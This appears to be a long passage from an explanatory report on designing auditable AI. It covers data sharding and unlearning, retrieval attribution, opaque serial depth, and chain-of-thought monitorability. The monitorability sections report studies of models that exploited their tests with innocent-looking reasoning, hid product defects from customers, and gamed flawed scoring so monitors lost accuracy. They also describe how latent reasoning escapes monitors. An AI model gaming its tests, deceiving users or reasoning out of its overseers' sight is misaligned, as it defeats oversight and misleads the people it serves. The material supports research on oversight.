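Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by controlling which data reach which part of the model. The separated questions in the previous section could not affect each other's answers because no path connected them. The same principle applies to training data.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to help companies delete people's data on request. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training, and the system combines their predictions on each new case by vote. The developer can also feed in each shard a slice at a time, saving a copy of the model before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer removes it and retrains that shard's model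 from the last copy saved before the record's slice.

Suppose the lender has 100,000 past loans in 20 shards of 5,000. To remove one loan, it retrains one model on 4,999 loans and leaves the other 19 models unchanged. An ordinary design would need a new model trained on 99,999 loans, so sharding takes about 5% of the work, even without slices. The lender saves less work when several people request removal at once. Eight requests affect 20 × (1 − 0.95⁸), or about 6.7 shards on average, which requires about a third of a full retraining. Sixty requests affect about 19 of the 20 shards, so the lender saves almost no work.

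Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each to handle eight deletion requests on a simple dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speedup for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

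SISA makes it possible to determine what the system would have decided if a particular record had never been in the training data. Sometimes the votes are enough to determine this without retraining. If 12 of the lender's models vote to refuse an applicant and 8 vote to approve, removing any one past loan can change at most one vote, so at least 11 would still refuse, and the risk officer knows that no single loan decided the case.

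If the vote is 11 to 9, one changed vote would produce a tie, so a single loan could matter. She can't tell from SISA which one. She would have to test each of the 55,000 loans behind the 11 refusals. Each test takes a twentieth of the work of a full retraining, so testing them all would take as much work as 2,750 full retrainings. Retraining also involves chance, so she would need to repeat it to be sure that a changed vote was due to the missing loan.

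Voting is also hard to apply to a model that generates text. The lender's models could vote on a verdict, but they could less easily vote on the wording of a letter. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes SISA's majority vote as unsuitable for most of the database tasks it studies, which needed new ways to combine the models' outputs. More recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still develops SISA on image classifiers.

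### SILO: sensitive text outside the weights

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) designed a system for text that a developer may later have to remove, such as copyrighted books. They trained the model's weights only on text in the public domain or under permissive licences. They put all other text in a separate datastore, which the model searches as it writes.

In the more successful version, the datastore holds each word together with a numerical summary of the text before it. To choose its next word, the system looks for stored passages whose preceding text resembles what it has written so far, and notes which words came next in them. It then blends two predictions:

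probability of a word = λ × prediction from the weights + (1 − λ) × prediction from the datastore

Suppose the lender keeps its past loan files in the datastore and sets λ to 0.6. If the weights give "refused" a probability of 0.3 and the datastore gives it 0.8, the combined probability is (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. The risk officer can see which files produced the 0.32, delete one of them and recalculate.

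Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On eight kinds of text, mostly unlike anything in the training data, the datastore reduced average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. That closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text. They also tested the effect of removing the Harry Potter novels from the datastore. Perplexity on each novel averaged 12.9 when the datastore contained the other six and 16.5 when it contained none of the seven, close to the 17.4 of the model without a datastore.

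SILO therefore shows which stored passages made a word more likely, and what the prediction would be without them. But the calculation treats the text already written as fixed. If an old loan file influenced the model's reasoning 200 words earlier, the sum for "refused" won't include that effect. To measure it, the risk officer would have to delete the file and generate the whole response again. SILO also can't trace the model's weights to the training texts that shaped them, and those weights make their own prediction and determine which stored passages count as similar.

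### FlexOlmo: one expert for each dataset

The third design still trains the model on sensitive data but gives each dataset its own weights. It is a kind of mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's smaller networks, called experts. Developers usually train all the experts together, so no expert corresponds to a particular source of data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from one trained on public text. Each data owner can freeze the public model and train one new expert alongside it on only the owner's data. The developer then combines the experts without having to train them together.

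Leaving an expert out of FlexOlmo immediately removes its dataset's contribution, so FlexOlmo can show what the model would write if it had never trained on that dataset. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four datasets averaged 47.8 across a range of tests, while a model trained on all the data at once, using about twice the computing power, averaged 51.5.

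The guarantee applies only to whole datasets. If one expert learned from a million news articles, they all share its weights, so the developer still has to estimate which articles mattered. Removing the news expert also doesn't remove the influence of an article that someone copied into the Reddit data. The router's choices show which experts handled a token, but not whether the output would have been different without them. *FlexMoRE* (2026) adapts the design to use smaller experts, which could make it practical to divide the data more finely.

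The separation weakens slightly if developers take the optional step of tuning the router on public text that each owner has selected for its resemblance to the private data. A strict auditor might prefer a version without this step, because one owner's selection could affect how the router treats the remaining experts.

### Retrieved, matching and causal sources

Suppose the lender's model writes a refusal letter that cites section 4 of the lending policy. The lender would need different evidence for each of three claims: that the model retrieved this section, that the letter matches it, and that the section caused the refusal.

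A log can show whether the system retrieved the section, but not whether the model used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if the answer causally depends on the cited passage. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a model five passages and a question, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again to test how easily its citation would change. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him, but after the change it gave the same answer and cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation switched to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based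 on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The altered passage did contain part of the answer, so the new citation had some basis, but the original source was still available and supported the answer better.

OLMoTrace, another Ai2 system, searches an index of all the training data of Ai2's open models, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in those data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical response. Its developers caution that users should not treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

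Two experiments support that warning. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them. Some had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. Removing partial matches as well lowered the figure to about 1%. In a similar experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), a model completed 74.4% of the test passages, although none appeared word for word in its training data.

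Matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in longer pieces of code stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first. Matches may also fall outside the text an auditor needs to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) analysed moral judgements and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself.

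Developers' descriptions can blur the difference between training text that resembles an output and training text that caused it. Guide Labs announced that its concept-based model, Steerling-8B, could trace any token it generated to its training data. But Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* describes a search for the training text closest in meaning, which doesn't show that the text had any effect.

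To show that section 4 caused the refusal, the lender has to rerun the model without it. This test can mislead if section 7 also justifies a refusal, because removing either section alone would not change the refusal. The lender can try removing both, since it supplied them when it ran the model. If the suspected cause is in the training data, the lender needs a design that keeps the data separate, or the money to retrain the model.

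### Guarantees and estimates

These designs support the case for choosing audit questions early, because a developer can't separate the data after training has mixed it. Their guarantees are also stronger than a concept bottleneck's, because a model can't learn from records it never received.

However, each guarantee covers only divisions chosen in advance. A lender that trains one expert for each region can find out what its system would do without the Scottish loans. If a regulator asks about loans that one broker arranged across the whole country, the lender must estimate the answer or retrain several experts. Bourtoule and colleagues found that a company can save further work if it can predict which groups will ask for deletion and arranges its data accordingly. A lender that expected questions about brokers could similarly divide its loans by broker.

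Records within a shard or an expert still share weights, so each record's contribution can only be estimated. The risk officer could use a post-hoc method, such as influence scores, to choose 20 suspicious loans from a shard of 5,000, then retrain that shard's model without each of them in turn. With 20 shards, this would take about as much work as one full retraining, apart from any repeats to rule out chance. She would learn whether any of the 20 had changed the verdict, but not whether the scores had missed a more important loan.

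## Monitoring questions and limits on unwritten reasoning

Keeping training data in separate parts of a model gives a firm guarantee because no path carries information between them. The argument for relying on a model's chain of thought also depends on the paths information can take. In a standard transformer, information can get from the upper layers back to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough piece of reasoning has to pass through text. Anyone with the design can check this before training, but it is harder to tell from the design whether the text will answer a monitoring question, such as whether the lender's model is using an applicant's religion.

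### Why a transformer has to write

The argument is about serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers requires little serial work because a parallel computer can add them in pairs, leaving 512 numbers, then 256, and so on until it finishes in ten rounds. Other problems, including some planning problems in which the results of each action are uncertain, have no such shortcut if certain widely believed but unproved conjectures are true.

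A transformer does an enormous amount of parallel work before each token, but its layers limit how much serial work it can do.

Other architectures loosen this limit:

- A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With four loops, a 60-layer model does 240 layers of work between tokens.
- A model with continuous latent thought feeds the activations from its last layer straight back into its first layer, without choosing a token. Meta's COCONUT works this way.
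- A model with persistent memory can store activations and read them back in a later conversation, so unwritten reasoning can build up over many requests.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) proves that a looped model can simulate a given number of chain-of-thought steps with the same number of loops. But a small number of loops may change little, since a 32-layer model that loops twice applies as many layers between tokens as a 64-layer model that doesn't loop. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need less written reasoning.

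A developer can add loops to a looped transformer after training. Huginn, a research model, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis of looped transformers, says that a company could increase the number of loops under competitive pressure. It also notes that larger looped models have used only two to four loops, so nobody knows whether hundreds would help frontier models. An auditor therefore needs to know how many loops a model uses and how many it could use.

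Limiting the loops for each token may not be enough to limit unwritten reasoning. In one proposed variant, different loops share the stored data that attention reads, and Redwood Research calculates that the possible length of unwritten reasoning then grows with the number of tokens. The Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that need written reasoning, but this preference would be hard to apply without a way to measure how much unwritten reasoning each architecture allows.

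### Calculating opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on what a developer chooses to call a layer. The three Google DeepMind researchers treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes one or two numbers and produces another. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

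depth of a network = the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function

"Reasonable" here means that the circuit's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a table of the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points that people can read, such as written tokens.

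Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations, one after another | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply the unit's activation function (1) | 2 |
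| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), apply the activation function (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply by weights (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so a wider network is only slightly deeper. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, for a total of 25.

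The same method gives an upper bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27B version, each at the longest text it can handle. The bound for the 27B version is 11,322 + 20 × log₂*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20. The 11,662 figure is for 131,072 tokens, where the logarithm is 17.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that takes only seconds to calculate a bound. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways to make the circuit shallower. The program needs only the architecture, so a developer can compare designs before paying to train any of them. For example, it gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with about 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

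The differences between architecture families are much larger. In the table below, *L* is the number of layers (60 in the example), *D* the number of activations per token (4,096), *T* the number of tokens (65,536) and *K* the number of latent thoughts (1,000). The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show relative growth and aren't comparable with the Gemma bounds.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
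|---|---|---|
| Transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,680 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* | 787,152 |
| Transformer with latent thoughts | *L* × *K* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,680,000 |
| Model with unreadable persistent memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | – |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so unwritten reasoning can continue through the whole text. Doubling the text's length raises the transformer's depth from 1,680 to 1,740 but almost doubles the recurrent network's depth.

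The label "recurrent" can be misleading about a model's depth, however. Mamba models usually run as recurrent networks, but a parallel calculation produces the same output. The definition uses the shallowest circuit, so Redwood counts Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points the researchers mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use what passes through a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or checking what training rewarded at that point. They admit that neither approach cleanly defines "readable".

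Redwood's version, first published in September 2026, replaces much of this judgement with conditions on how the model came to produce its text. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three of them:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images, by imitating examples.
- Virtually all the tokens it can produce there got their meanings from that training. A model that invents its own use for a set of new symbols doesn't qualify.
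- Nobody has since changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its activations.

Developers therefore can't pass learning signals backwards through the tokens as if the tokens were ordinary activations. That would adjust the tokens to suit the next layer, and nothing would make the result meaningful to a person.

These conditions depend only on where the text came from, so ordinary post-training, including reinforcement learning and learning from another model's output, leaves the score unchanged even if the chain of thought becomes garbled. Redwood chose this rule because it wants developers to be able to work out the score before training. It also thinks the effect of reinforcement learning on readability would be hard to quantify exactly.

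For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

For the 60-layer example, this is 60 × (48 + 16 + 17) = 4,860. Four loops would raise it to 19,440, and a thousand latent thoughts to 4.86 million. The deepest open-weight model that reasons in text scores no more than 17,000. This gap is the best argument for the measure and for Redwood's proposal that companies disclose it. Scaling up ordinary transformers adds depth slowly, so a very large jump almost certainly means the architecture has changed.

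Smaller differences in score are less informative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it performs a long series of trivial operations, which Redwood regards as a flaw in the definition. Some models that revise a whole passage at once score low, although Redwood expects their reasoning to be harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning.

### How low the limit has to be

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has consulted experts on circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. In a post quoted in the online analysis of looped transformers, Irving reports their shared view that a limit on depth has to be very low to be much use. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The analysis assumes that this means hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform far more than 100 serial operations. Under one earlier definition, however, a model relied mainly on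 text if it performed up to 100,000 serial operations without writing. Its author counted about 400 per token for GPT-3, so a similar model could loop 250 times and still qualify.

The mathematics supports Irving to some extent. The theorems describe how depth must grow as a problem gets larger. For some problems, for example, circuit depth probably has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's size. But an auditor can't use them to determine which tasks are impossible at a depth of 4,490. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so even the smallest Gemma 3 bound is more than 200 times as large.

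Experiments also suggest that modest increases in depth matter. Researchers can estimate the longest task a model can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. One estimate from open-weight models, cited in the analysis, is that 1.3 times as many layers doubles this length. If that held generally, doubling the layers would make it about six times as long. But according to the analysis, the experiments had several confounding factors, and extra loops would probably help less than extra layers.

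Redwood calls depth a proxy to be reported alongside direct measurements of monitorability and of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, not a replacement for them. Those measurements depend on the choice of tasks and on how hard the testers try, and they require a trained model. A developer can therefore use depth as a warning about a radically different design before those tests are possible, but not to certify a design as safe. For example, OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth doesn't show how monitorable Astra is.

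Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed a set of direct tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In one kind, the testers change something in the prompt that affects the model's behaviour, and a monitor has to detect the effect from the model's reasoning. In another, the monitor has to identify a step that any correct solution must include. In a third, it has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

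### Explicit and latent reasoning compared

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in their activations. They ran each model on the same question with and without a hint, a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. If the model gave that answer only when it saw the hint, they counted it as relying on the hint. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it.

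All the models came from one small base model, Llama 3.2 1B. Two of the training methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, produced latent reasoning. CODI trains the model to reach the same result as a version that writes out its steps, and SIM-CoT also trains each latent state to correspond to a written step. Some of the models didn't rely on hints consistently, so the researchers trained all the models further until they did.

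The table gives results on sets of questions that were not used to train the monitors. The score is the probability that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen case of reliance above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and monitor | Maths | Everyday social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, monitor reads the text | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe reads activations | 0.91 | 0.76 |
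| CODI, monitor reads latent states translated into words | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe reads activations | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, probe reads activations | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Written reasoning was useful in maths because relying on the hint often left a contradiction. The final answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the hint had made the difference, and in 4% of the others. On everyday questions, a model can find a plausible reason for almost any answer. The reasoning on these questions failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the cases where the hint had made the difference, and in 7% of the others. When the researchers substituted unrelated reasoning to force a mismatch, the score of a monitor that read the text rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

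Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written. An overseer who can read only text would still be worse off with a latent-reasoning model, because by default it shows only an answer. Translating the latent states into text wasn't always informative. On everyday questions, SIM-CoT's own decoder turned nearly all of the states into the same fragment, beginning with "People".

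The study's models used a handful of latent states on short problems, so it doesn't test the main worry about latent reasoning. A much larger model that planned for thousands of steps might be harder to read. The probes also learned from labelled examples of the behaviour, so they don't replace a written record when nobody knows what to look for.

### A model that revises whole passages

Google DeepMind adapted DiffusionGemma from one of its Gemma 4 models. It starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the model's internal representations of all the tokens it might put there, weighted by their probabilities.

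*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates an opaque serial depth of up to 608,016 for DiffusionGemma over 48 revisions, 28.6 times the original Gemma model's 21,235. If people can read what passes between revisions, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the original. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure would typically be about a third as large.

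The researchers tested whether the blend was readable by removing every token with a probability of 3% or less. The restricted model did as well as the original on coding, maths and science tests. The researchers then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched a word that ended up at or near the same position, or were close to one in meaning. The other tokens could still carry reasoning that nobody understands.

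The researchers also ran OpenAI's monitorability tests and found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as the original, even though its chains of thought were shorter, which would normally make a model less monitorable. One possible reason is that most of its responses filled many blocks, and the model reads each finished block as ordinary text before it starts the next.

Within a block, however, the final text can leave out a necessary step. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. An auditor who wanted to know how the model got those numbers would need a record of the revisions as well as the answer.

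DiffusionGemma therefore suggests that a design can be only partly judged before training. The blend is biased towards real words because of how the developers built it, and anyone could have seen that before training. But Engels and colleagues could show that the model can work from a few readable words only after it had been trained. They warn that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make a similar model much more opaque. Redwood still classifies DiffusionGemma as having high depth, and doubts that this kind of interpretation will work as well on larger models.

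### Necessary but not sufficient

Even when a model has to write, its text may not contain what a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, made this precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a monitor wants to predict whether a coding agent's program will cheat on its tests. The improvement it can get from reading the reasoning, compared with seeing only the prompt, has an upper limit:

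improvement in accuracy ≤ √(2 × information the reasoning gives about cheating)

The information is what the reasoning adds to the prompt, measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If it is 0.02 nats, even a perfect monitor can gain at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, from the reasoning. If it is zero, the reasoning doesn't help the monitor.

Reading an agent's reasoning can improve monitoring only if the reasoning shares information with the program the agent writes. It does whenever the agent needs the reasoning to write the program, but that isn't enough. A monitor might learn which variable names the agent will use but not whether it will cheat. A low opaque serial depth therefore can't guarantee monitorability, even if it forces a model to write out its reasoning.

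A real monitor can also do worse than this limit allows. It may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the program, or interpret the program correctly and still fail to recognise cheating. A better architecture won't correct the second error.

The researchers then trained models on three tasks whose flawed scoring let a model earn a high score without doing the work properly. On two of the tasks, monitors became much less accurate, even though the reward depended only on the task score and not on the reasoning text. The architecture and its opaque serial depth stayed the same, so a developer who checked only the architecture would have missed the decline.

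### Training a model to be more monitorable

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested this in October with an extra stage of training that needs neither examples of misbehaviour nor feedback from a monitor. The model produces several pieces of reasoning and answers for the same prompt. It then receives a reward for each answer according to how much likelier that answer is after its own reasoning:

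reward = log(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the sampled reasoning) ÷ length of the answer

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the ratio is 2 and the reward is positive. If the reasoning makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from developing a private code.

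One experiment applied this extra training to a coding model that had learned to exploit its tests while its reasoning looked innocent. Before the training, 86.3% of the model's programs exploited the tests, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. Afterwards, 26.6% exploited them, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9% of honest programs. Rewarding the model only for longer reasoning produced reasoning about as long as the extra training did, but the monitor then caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

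The result was stronger with a customer-support model that had learned to hide product defects. The monitor caught 93.1% of deceptive answers, up from 39.5%, and the model denied defects less than half as often as before. Part of the improvement in both experiments came from better behaviour rather than more revealing text.

The method also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether a response would be safe rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, and the reasoning became shorter. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to safe and unsafe responses, so a monitor can't score well by always guessing the more common type.

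These results suggest that a fall in monitorability may not be permanent, at least in a model that still writes its reasoning. They don't show that a company can adopt any architecture and restore monitorability later, because the models all reasoned in text. The researchers say further work must establish whether the gains survive more training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring. In the coding experiment, the monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

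### Faithful reasoning and detectable behaviour

Evidence that a chain of thought is faithful to the model's computation doesn't show that a monitor can use it to detect a behaviour, or vice versa. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents two case studies that illustrate this.

In the first experiment, a model looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed a pattern in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning had some connection to the computation. But a jury of three AI models couldn't reliably judge whether the analyses were correct, partly correct or incorrect, even with the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. It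 was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, so the problem was probably the jury rather than the text.

The second study added a false claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 cases, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the test didn't show that the reasoning helped. About 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert. However, seven attempts to find a specific internal mechanism failed, and the study couldn't establish whether the text described how the claim had influenced the model.

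*Monitorability Is Trainable* found a similar separation. On the safety benchmarks, the extra training made responses easier to predict from the reasoning, but tests that cut the reasoning short didn't show that its influence on the final response had increased.

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about oversight state which links between computation, text, answer and monitor they have tested and which they have assumed. If the lender's model writes that it refused an applicant because of her debts, the regulator needs evidence that the verdict depended on her debts. To rely on a monitor that reads such explanations, the regulator also needs to know how often the monitor detects refusals that depended on the applicant's religion, and whether it does better than a monitor that sees only the application and the verdict.

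## What the design constraints cost

A lender that wants a readable model, or one whose reasoning a regulator can monitor, may face four drawbacks. The model may make more mistakes. It may need more computing power to reach the same accuracy. Staff may have to spend time labelling concepts, dividing up the data or interpreting the result. The lender may also have to turn down a new architecture that would have improved the model. The measured size of each drawback depends heavily on what researchers held equal between the models they compared. For example, a model with few parameters can look efficient even if it does as much arithmetic for each token as a model several times its size.

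### Accuracy on structured data

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables. The best-known evidence is the three-rule list for predicting arrests, which had false positive and false negative rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also gives reasons to expect such results elsewhere. Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. An analyst who can read a model may also notice mistakes in the data and correct them before training the next version.

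COMPAS is only one commercial product, so a list that matches it may still be worse than the best model anyone could train on those records. Refaeli and colleagues' experiments are a harder test of the simplest readable designs. In those experiments, plain additive models were much less accurate than models that allowed some interactions between inputs. The researchers could therefore reduce the loss of accuracy without using an opaque network.

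Gao and colleagues, in their survey of intrinsic designs, describe a common form of this compromise:

score = constant + one curve for each input + one surface for each pair of inputs

A loan model with 30 inputs has 30 curves, which a risk officer could look through in an afternoon. It also has up to 435 surfaces, one for each pair of inputs, which would take her much longer to check. Including these surfaces reduces the loss of accuracy but gives her more to review. The survey also describes a less successful compromise, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a visible curve for every connection. They often need a lot of computing power, train unstably and do worse than ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows.

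Results on images and text are more mixed. Koh and colleagues' concept bottlenecks lost little accuracy on x-rays and birds, where experts already had a good list of concepts. Splitting the training data into shards reduced accuracy far more on ImageNet than on a simple dataset of purchases. FlexOlmo scored lower than a model trained on all the data at once, but that model also used more computing power, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of separation alone.

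### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has measured the effects of taking readability much further in language models. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each unit connects to many others, so training can spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections. They trained small models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

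The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task with every other unit's activation fixed at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text about equally well.

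The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. In general, the circuits could do their tasks on their own, and switching them off while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

Another circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did choose wrongly on long lists. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

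The sparse models used for these explanations needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable ability. Better methods could narrow the gap, but the researchers think sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

The method also took a lot of engineering work. Even after the automatic search, the researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. A bank's questions about its loan model would be far more complicated.

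When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret, but they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this problem and the extra computation as limits of the method. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of the weights in an ordinary dense model.

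OpenAI's researchers also tried a less demanding use of the method. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change back, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on colons, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training such a sparse partner only on a narrow subject, such as deception, to support a safety case. The developer could then keep its efficient model, but the explanation would be post-hoc, and someone would have to check that the two models worked in the same way.

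### What looped models gain

A developer that avoids latent reasoning gives up whatever it would have added to the model. The best evidence of how much that is comes from looped transformers, which run each token through the same layers more than once. As Raschka explains, looping saves the memory that extra layers' weights would need. It doesn't save computation, because a second pass through 22 layers takes about as much as a pass through 22 new ones.

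Early results looked dramatic partly because the comparisons ignored the extra computation that looped models do. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and a twin that passed through the shared layers only once. After the same 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn solved 9% to 10% of a set of school maths problems and its twin about 2%. The two models had the same design and data, but Huginn did far more computation per token. Its full training run used nearly as much computation as a conventional model with 32 billion parameters would have needed.

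*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, with four passes, is comparable to Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model. Ouro scored higher on school maths (78.9 to 72.9) and lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.4 to 73.2). But four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much computation per token as one pass through 5.6 billion. Ouro was also trained on different data and only about a fifth as many tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

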